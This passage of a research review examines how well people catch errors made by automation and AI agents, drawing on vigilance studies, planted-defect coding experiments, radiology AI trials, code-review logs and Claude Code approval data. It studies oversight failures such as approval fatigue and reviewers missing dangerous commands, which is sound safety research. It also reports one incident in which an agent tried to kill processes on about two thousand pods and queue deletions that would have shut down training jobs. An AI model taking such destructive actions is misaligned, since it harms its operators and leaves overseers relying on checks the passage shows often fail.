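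If this is right, a company cannot solve the problem by hiring senior engineers and telling them to be careful. But "cannot be prevented" is a strong claim, because experiments that show particular kinds of training and instruction failed cannot rule out that a better kind would work.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer is less reassuring than it sounds, especially if both people look at the same AI-generated summary. The finding is weaker evidence against the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, because a crew working together can share a mistaken assumption in a way that two people checking separately cannot.

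### Rare targets in visual search

Every few minutes in the gauge experiment, the computer left a failure for people to catch. Reviewers of good automation may wait much longer between failures, and research on visual search shows how such rarity affects detection. In a typical search experiment, people decide whether a picture contains a particular target, such as a weapon in a bag, and the experimenter can vary how many of the pictures contain one.

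People miss more targets in visual searches when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in detail. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts that people in their research missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Researchers have since found the effect with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage images and driving hazards.

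Applied to 1,000 pictures, those miss rates give:

| | Target in 50% of pictures | Target in 1% of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 500 | 10 |
| Targets found | 465 | 7 |
| Targets missed | 35 | 3 |

The hit rate falls from 93 to 70 per cent, but the total number of misses also falls because there are far fewer targets. Similarly, a company that replaces a poor agent with a good one may merge fewer faults even though its reviewers have become worse at catching them. The lower total does not show that review works as well as before. If the rare faults are the most harmful, the company may be no better off.

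In one respect, these experiments are a better guide to code review than Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display, because the older vigilance studies used signals that appeared briefly and vanished. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) notes that a medical image stays visible until the expert chooses to move on, as a pull request does. Having time to look therefore does not fully protect against misses. The same article estimates that only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, so radiologists look for targets even rarer than those in Wolfe's experiment.

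*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes two of several explanations for the effect. People may demand stronger evidence before they call something a target, which is the shift in threshold that signal detection theory predicts. They may also stop searching too early because they have learned that most pictures contain nothing. An engineer may therefore see the odd line and let it pass, or stop before she reaches it.

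*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. The researchers had 60 people from the general population search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and recorded how often their minds wandered. If they are right, asking a reviewer to lower her threshold for reporting a fault would not help much, because she is thinking about something else when the fault appears.

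Reviewers usually look for several kinds of fault at once, and some are rarer than others. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that, in an experiment with multiple targets, performance improved step by step as a target became more common. An engineer who often finds missing tests but almost never finds a security hole might therefore keep catching missing tests while getting worse at catching security holes, and her overall hit rate would not reveal the change.

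Attempts to undo the low-prevalence effect have had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also susceptible, and that much of the earlier research found the effect hard to reduce. Some newer experiments report improvements from rewards, intrinsic motivation or false feedback about performance. False feedback would be hard to use for long in a company, because reviewers would eventually compare it with what happened to the code. Probe trials are closer to the planted, or seeded, errors that Yin and colleagues propose.

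### When automation does more of the job

A coding tool can point to a suspicious line, explain what is wrong with it, propose a fix or apply the fix itself. Researchers use "degree of automation" to mean how much of a task automation takes over. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Higher degrees generally improved performance when the automation worked and worsened it when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

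For each experiment, the meta-analysis ranked the versions by degree of automation and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Differences that were not statistically significant counted as ties. A correlation of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse. The average was +0.51 for routine performance, from 16 experiments, and −0.34 for performance after a failure, from nine. These correlations measure how consistently performance moved in one direction, not how much it changed, so a small but reliable drop could produce the same correlation as a large one.

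The contrast was sharper in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her co-authors therefore recommended keeping people involved in choosing actions where recovery from failure matters. By that standard, an engineer should let an agent diagnose a bug but stay involved in deciding how to fix it. The advice is plausible, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, because the others did not measure performance after a failure.

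"Failure" in that measure also means only that the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task themselves, as the engineer would if her agents went offline on the day of a release. She would know about the outage, but a subtle fault in a pull request gives her no such warning. These correlations are therefore better evidence of how well she could take over than of whether she would catch the fault.

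Even when automation worked, more of it did not help in every experiment. In an experiment by Calhoun and colleagues on routing unmanned aircraft, routine performance got worse with more automation. The meta-analysis also found no sign that the number of concurrent tasks changed the overall pattern. This does not necessarily contradict the gauge experiments, because only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had a single task, and they compared degrees of automation instead of testing whether people noticed its errors.

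### A disputed test with nuclear operators

All but four of the 18 experiments used students, so it was unclear whether the lumberjack effect applied to professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of automation. More automation did not make the crews worse at handling failures, and it did not reduce their workload. Their situation awareness, or grasp of what was going on in the plant, improved with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts a decline.

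Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection was that a valve in the simulated plant failed to close, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. It is not surprising that working software helped the crews deal with a broken valve. For a code reviewer, the equivalent would be an agent that correctly helps her investigate a fault in an old payment system. A review checkpoint, however, has to deal with cases where the agent's own work is wrong.

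They also questioned the measure of situation awareness, which relied on crews' judgments of how important different readings were, not their knowledge of what the readings currently showed. A trained operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study also did not measure routine performance. It split crews into groups that met the conditions in different orders, and each group had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved when there was more automation.

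The objection about the valve seems decisive for human review, but it does not show that the lumberjack effect holds for experts, which Wickens and colleagues accept remains an open question. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers should be wary of using experiments on one to predict performance in the other. This warning is reasonable for a nuclear plant, where crews have procedures, colleagues and years of training. It applies less clearly to the low-prevalence effect, which researchers have found in working radiologists and airport screeners.

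### Failure rates and time in the laboratory

The gauge experiments also differ from code review in how often failures occur. Even with the more reliable computer, participants faced a failure every five minutes on average. If 1 per cent of changes are faulty, an engineer who reviews ten a day will see a faulty one about every two weeks. The low-prevalence effect suggests that she would miss a larger share of faults than someone who sees them often, but nobody can calculate her detection rate from experiments in which people watched gauges for two hours.

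Other differences should make the reviewer's job easier than the participants' task. Participants had ten seconds to respond, could not pause the simulation and could not investigate a suspicious reading.

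## Experiments with people checking the work of current AI

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in an AI agent's code and gave programmers the time and means to investigate, which the people watching gauges had lacked. The programmers still missed most of the faults that the automatic checks did not expose.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35. Six rated themselves beginners in Python programming, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each had six short tasks, such as totalling a member's charges and refunds. The coding agent wrote its solution straight into the file, and participants could then read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about it. They could submit it only after it passed automatic checks, and they were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic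 functionality.

Each participant met each of three conditions twice:

- correct code, which passed the checks;
- a silent defect, where the code was wrong but still passed;
- a visible failure, where the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success, so a manager learns very little from hearing that a reviewer is confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy with an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. They built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.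 People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Attempts that fixed the silent defect took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 for the others. Some of the extra time went into fixing the defect and testing the fix after finding it, so the difference does not show that five more minutes would have been enough for the other attempts to succeed. The tasks also varied a lot in difficulty. Participants caught 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task, which took 6.1 minutes on average, and only 8 per cent in the hardest, which took 8.7.

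The easiest defect was in the billing task, where the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 attempts got towards a test of that kind:

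| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without following this route. The biggest loss is between the first two rows. Nearly all of these people did some checking, but many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. This makes activity logs a poor way for a company to judge reviewers, because a log would show extra checking in 65 of the 71 attempts. Keystrokes would be even less useful, because participants spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62 per cent) than when they missed it (43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

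Participants who were more skilled in Python tended to catch more defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of them, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents was not associated with catching defects. The beginner and advanced groups were tiny, but the pattern suggests choosing reviewers for their coding skill rather than their experience with agents. The experiment did not have anyone review a human colleague's code, so it cannot show whether people check an agent's work less carefully.

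### How recent success and failure affect the next review

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure prompts people to check the next task more closely, and that a single success may be enough to undo this. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This would matter a great deal for an engineer with good agents, who will nearly always be reviewing just after a success.

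The 11 attempts came from only six people, too few to support a strong conclusion, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The difference remained after they adjusted for task difficulty. But across the whole experiment, participants caught 39 per cent of silent defects before a visible failure and 40 per cent after one. If the extra scrutiny had just worn off, detection should have returned to about 39 per cent, but it fell to 9 per cent. Either one correct task made people less careful than they had been at the start, or those six people were unusual.

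Feedback may have had a more useful effect. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, which reviewers seldom learn at work. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They got better at recognising a defect when they had evidence of it, though they did not check more often. Practice with the interface may explain part of the gain, and so may suspicion. One participant began to look for traps after failing a task that had seemed to go well.

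In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that, in his own experiments, systems that gave people direct answers instead of supporting their deliberation were associated with growing reliance over time. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The format that saves the most time in the first month could therefore make people worse at detecting errors later. The article is a policy commentary and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Spatola also reports that human expertise still sways people more than algorithmic expertise does, which suggests that deference is not peculiar to AI.

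### Wrong AI advice to doctors

Programmers in a laboratory may not care much about a made-up billing task. Researchers have also tested doctors, who have years of practice at the judgement involved, by giving them deliberately wrong advice.

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

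| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm of wrong advice, because every mammogram came with a suggestion and the correct ones presumably raised the figures in the first column. Nobody measured how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

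*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then read the same cases with AI six weeks later. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 per cent, or from about ten cancers to five or six.

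The same readers did better with AI on 14 healthy cases, even though the system had wrongly flagged them. They correctly cleared 21 per cent of these cases alone and 39 per cent with AI. AI may have raised the readers' threshold for calling anything suspicious, which would reduce both hits and false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so a general change between the two readings could also have contributed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the full paper, describes the research as a pilot study. The researchers had also selected many test cases that the system got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the set, but this doesn't show how often it misses them in a clinic.

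In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient if the AI has marked the right place but dangerous if it has not.

Experience seems to protect reviewers from some kinds of AI mistake more than others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI marked false findings on some of the scans. On those scans, inexperienced readers gave an all-clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers gave one in 19 of 30 both times. Experts can inspect a marked spot and reject it, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses something,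 which may be why the experienced screening readers did so badly when the AI system missed a cancer. If the same holds for software, a senior engineer is more likely to be misled by an AI summary of a pull request that leaves out the dangerous line than by one that raises false alarms.

Trials with chatbots also show losses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered unaltered advice, and half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent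 with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three flawed cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those.

The course evidently did not make the doctors immune to flawed advice, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every doctor took it. The trial also had no group working without the chatbot, so it cannot show whether flawed advice left the doctors worse off than no advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* comes closer to that comparison. AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. The models in both trials are now old, but *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used the same design with ChatGPT-5.1 to test a warning. Doctors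 who saw the warning reasoned better than those who did not.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when the AI system is wrong. Reviewers may also reject good work, so a company deciding whether to keep a checkpoint needs to know how they affect results when the system is right.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before chatbots were in wide use. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

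Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and others in which an AI system was 73 per cent accurate at two tasks. People identifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People identifying fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which is worse than the AI by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine, a worry Bainbridge also had about operators.

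*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, which suggested that it might be fading. But the same team's later analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again finds a loss against the better of the two, this time of 0.35, with considerable uncertainty (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). It covers only generative AI and draws on almost entirely different studies. Only 171 of its 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI system alone. AI agents chose the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step.

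Neither average settles how well review checkpoints work. In most of the earlier experiments, a person saw the AI system's recommendation and then gave a final answer, which is more like the hiring manager with her coloured scores than an engineer running code. The averages also don't account for how much harm each error does.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across very different experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies in the 2024 analysis and found tentative evidence that people and AI did better together where participants learned whether their answers had been right. Explanations from the AI system were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. This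 fits the improvement among the programmers who saw their first results.

### Supervising several agents

None of these experiments tested how a reviewer's hit rate changes as she takes on more agents. Dissanayake's programmers worked with one agent on one task at a time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed 19 developers supervising coding agents on their own projects, with their own tasks and set-ups, and didn't assign some of them one agent and others several. In the mammography experiment, according to AuntMinnie, readers took a median of 25 seconds over cases with no AI prompts and 34 seconds over cases with four or more. This is only a faint parallel to overseeing more agents, because the prompts in each case were all in one woman's images, and cases with many prompts may have been harder anyway.

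Few experiments, if any, seem to have varied the number of current AI agents that one person oversees. The evidence that reviewers catch fewer faults as they take on more agents is therefore indirect. It consists of the queueing arithmetic, the drone simulations and the 1993 finding that people missed gauge failures only when they had other tasks to do. All three support the claim, but they cannot establish how many agents would overwhelm an engineer.

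A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could assign programmers at random to oversee one, three or six agents, plant the same silent defects for everyone, and count how many each group caught. Some groups would need a fixed time for each review, while others would decide how long to spend. If people with more agents caught fewer defects only when they set their own pace, they were hurrying, and a company could respond by setting aside time for review. If they caught fewer even with the time fixed, the problem was switching between agents, and the remedy would be to give each person fewer agents.

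### Volunteers and paid reviewers

Even that test would leave out what a salaried reviewer has at stake. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have checked a serious one more. An engineer who has to repair the payment system herself, or who signs off on it, has more reason to check whether the refund arrives. She also knows her own code, whereas the participants were seeing each task for the first time. For these reasons, 39 per cent could be too pessimistic.

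Other differences suggest that the figure is too optimistic. Two thirds of the tasks began with faulty code, so the low-prevalence effect had little chance to appear. The functions were short, while a real pull request can run to many files. The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses, so most were probably aware that they were being observed. Nobody can add up these influences to correct the figure.

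The experiments provide the least evidence about how checking changes over time. Participants did only a handful of tasks, without years on the job or a backlog of work. Over several months with the same agents, a reviewer might learn where they go wrong and target her checks better, as the programmers did after one round of feedback, or she might check less after each success. A session of six tasks is too short to show which would happen.

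## Review logs and surveys from workplaces that use AI agents

Workplace records cover months of work, much longer than a session of six tasks. Software teams log who reviewed each pull request, when, and whether the reviewer wrote anything. A company that makes a coding agent can also log how often people approve the actions it proposes. These logs record people doing their own jobs on their own code. But since researchers didn't plant the faults, they don't know how many there were to find.

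### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the engineering staff a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company didn't limit how much its engineers could use AI tools. It gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and took no part in the analysis.

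The developers roughly met the target in April 2026. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests that month, up from 21 a month in early 2025, and about 90 per cent of them carried the company's label for AI-authored work. Total volume had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

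The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. People also wrote review comments on fewer pull requests, down from about 39 to about 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

Because the total tripled, these percentages don't show how much the counts changed. The table applies them to a company whose pull requests rise from 1,000 to 3,100 a month.

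| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 390 | 650 |
| Silent approval only | 500 | 1,460 |
| No human review | 110 | 990 |
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each commented on about the same number. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. Each person seems to have had a fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work went through with silent approval or no human review. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold.

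The table also shows that "load per reviewer doubled" somewhat overstates the increase in reviewers' work. If we count only the pull requests that a person reviewed, the load per reviewer rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level.

Waiting times rose, as expected from the queueing argument. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes with a human comment took at least about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. Waits across all merged changes rose and then fell, but He and colleagues attribute the fall to the company sending fewer changes through careful human review, not to faster reviewing.

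The data come from one company, with no comparison company, and He and colleagues present the review trends only as description. The target may also have affected reviews. Delaying a colleague's pull request held down the number that management had promised to double, so reviewers might have given some of the silent approvals even if people had written all the code. Other companies may see less strain, because this one was unusually keen on AI and did not cap its use.

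### Whether the company needed less review

He and colleagues found no sign after the merge that the thinner review was letting more faults through. The share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not especially busy with repairs.

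Reviewers still scrutinised AI-authored code. He et al. compared AI-authored changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored changes were about as likely to get a human review, drew about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review.

One explanation is that much of the earlier review was unnecessary. An engineer can reasonably approve a version number change without comment, and the AI reviewers may have caught many of the faults that people used to catch. If so, the lighter checking was sensible rather than complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

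The same results would also appear if review had become much weaker while the agents improved. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 changes contain a fault and reviewers catch 60 per cent of them, so 20 faulty changes are merged. If better agents cut the faulty changes to 30 but reviewers catch only a third of them, the company still merges 20 per 1,000. Its revert rate stays flat even though the reviewers' hit rate has fallen by almost half. If the volume of changes has also tripled, the company merges three times as many faults in total. At the study company, reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times with AI use, though more slowly than the number of pull requests.

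These measures are also narrow. A revert appears only when somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of repairing it. The test of later fixes counted only those that the same author opened in the same repository within 7 or 14 days, so it would miss an error in the payment code that a colleague repaired, or one that was found when someone closed the quarterly accounts. Automated reviewers may also be partly responsible for the flat revert rate, because by the end they covered more changes than people did.

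He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, a developer opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as without AI, but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They cannot tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Part of the difference may come from wording, because they sorted pull requests largely by title, and AI tools write titles in a more regular style than people do.

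Some damage would not show up in any of these numbers for years. Code can become harder to change, engineers can lose track of how it works, and a security hole does no visible harm until somebody exploits it. He and colleagues claim only that their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The results do not support the stronger claim that the missing reviews were a waste of time.

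Tracking the changes for longer would help, but comparing reviewed changes with unreviewed ones would still be misleading. Engineers are likely to look hardest at the changes that worry them, so the most heavily reviewed changes could easily have the most faults. A company could avoid this bias by randomly choosing which ordinary changes get a full human review, then counting the faults in both groups a year later.

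### The same reviewers over several months

A company's review totals can shift because different people are reviewing. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing reviewers with their own earlier behaviour. The study covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in open-source projects during 2025, and put each person's reviews in chronological order.

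In the first tenth of their reviews, these people approved the change 27.9 per cent of the time, formally asked for changes 11.2 per cent of the time, and otherwise left comments without a verdict. In the last tenth, they approved 42.4 per cent of the time and asked for changes 5.6 per cent of the time. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79, and the number of words fell by 28 per cent. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, they found that 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, while 28 per cent became less approving.

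Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less and approve by reflex after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They reason that someone who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as closely.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An approval normally needs fewer comments than a request for changes, so if the agents had improved, approvals would have gone up and comments down even among reviewers who still read every line. The makers of the four main agents did update them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality.

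They did rule out some simpler explanations. The agents' pull requests were not getting smaller, and reviewers had not become more lenient towards everybody. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while the rate for agents' changes rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July. But the rate for agents' changes would also have risen if reviewers had noticed that the agents were getting better.

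Yu and colleagues also report that the rise followed the number of reviews a person had done rather than the calendar date, which would be evidence that it wasn't caused by a general improvement in the agents. But each reviewer's count goes up over time, so a statistical model can't easily separate the two effects. The increase was clear only for GitHub's Copilot; for the other three agents, it was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

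The timestamps do not show how carefully reviewers read either. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which more likely reflects a longer queue than more careful review. The log records when a review arrived but not when the reviewer started reading, so a ten-minute inspection after a day's wait looks the same as a ten-second one.

The finding by He and colleagues that AI-authored changes attract slightly more comments does not contradict any of this. They compared AI-authored changes with other changes from the same period, whereas Yu and colleagues compared the same reviewers over time. A reviewer might well write more on an agent's change than on a colleague's and still write less than she did six months ago.

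### Approving an agent's actions

Approving an agent's actions involves far more decisions than code review, often within a single afternoon. For most of its history, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

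Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Neither number by itself shows that people have stopped reading the prompts, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

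Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude Code presents a plan for the whole task, users reject it 39 per cent of the time, so they often do object when the tool asks about something they have a view on. The comparison is loose, though. A user may reject a sound plan because she wanted something else, but personal preference is seldom a reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

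Many users have turned the checkpoint off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have at some point either switched them off or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see.

To test how well human approval catches dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

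That hit rate is very low, well below the 39 per cent that Dissanayake and colleagues found for silent defects in code, even though these commands were meant to be obvious. Real users may do better, since the testers had no project of their own to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do much harm. The fall during a session may also have more than one cause. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so if the vendor did not time the dangerous commands at random, fast clickers would have received a disproportionate share of the late ones. Anthropic published the experiment when it was announcing an automated check that replaces most prompts, which gave it a reason to present the prompts unfavourably.

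Even with these doubts, the result weakens any safety case that depends on a person approving each command. If working engineers actually caught dangerous commands three times as often, about 40 per cent of the time, most of those commands would still get through.

Experienced users rely less on approving an agent's actions and more on interrupting it, a shift from human-in-the-loop approval towards human-on-the-loop supervision. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reproduces an earlier Anthropic study of how people supervise Claude Code, and Blockchain News reports its main figures. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per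 cent for new users.

Some experienced users are probably more alert, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them stepping in when something seems unusual. But users who approve every action can stop the agent by refusing the next one, while those who have turned approval off have to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if people were watching no more closely than before. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from the others at the start, and The Greek Courier notes that some of the change may just be users setting up the product the way they like it.

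The more important difference is timing, because an interruption may come too late to stop an irreversible action. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes on roughly two thousand pods (small groups of programs running on a cluster of computers) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. The automated check flagged the commands before they ran. An engineer approving commands by hand might have reached these after dozens of harmless ones.

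Fewer prompts also mean more work at the next checkpoint, code review. Engineers have more time to read code, but agents that are interrupted less also produce more of it. Anthropic says that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25 per cent more pull requests, though the customers who adopted it may have been more productive anyway. One of them, the self-driving company Nuro, runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests waiting for review by morning.

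### What reviewers say about their work

An approval in a log doesn't show whether the reviewer was satisfied with her own reading, so researchers have to ask reviewers directly. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and analysed 2,590 responses to a survey there in July and August 2026.

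Thirty-five per cent of respondents said that at least half the time they had reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Fifty-six per cent said keeping up with the volume had become harder, while 22 per cent said it had become easier. Respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted writing also reported whether particular problems had since become more or less common.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
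|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| The description lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

The last row is an improvement, probably because AI tools write a description where a hurried developer would have written nothing. Reviewers also reported no clear change in how often pull requests merged before they could review them. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, the share of changes without any human review grew a lot. Reviewers may never learn about changes that merged without their review.

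In the interviews, developers linked the pressure to managers' expectations and to colleagues in a hurry. One said of authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Several said that a reviewer used to be able to read a careful author's work more lightly, but that when she doesn't know how much of the code the author wrote or even read, she can infer little about it from the author's reputation.

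Of those surveyed, 71 per cent said their reviewing had shifted towards broader matters such as design and intent. This could be a good use of their time if AI reviewers reliably catch the smaller faults. However, 54 per cent said the AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. A subtle error in one line could therefore get past both the AI reviewer and a person who was thinking about the design.

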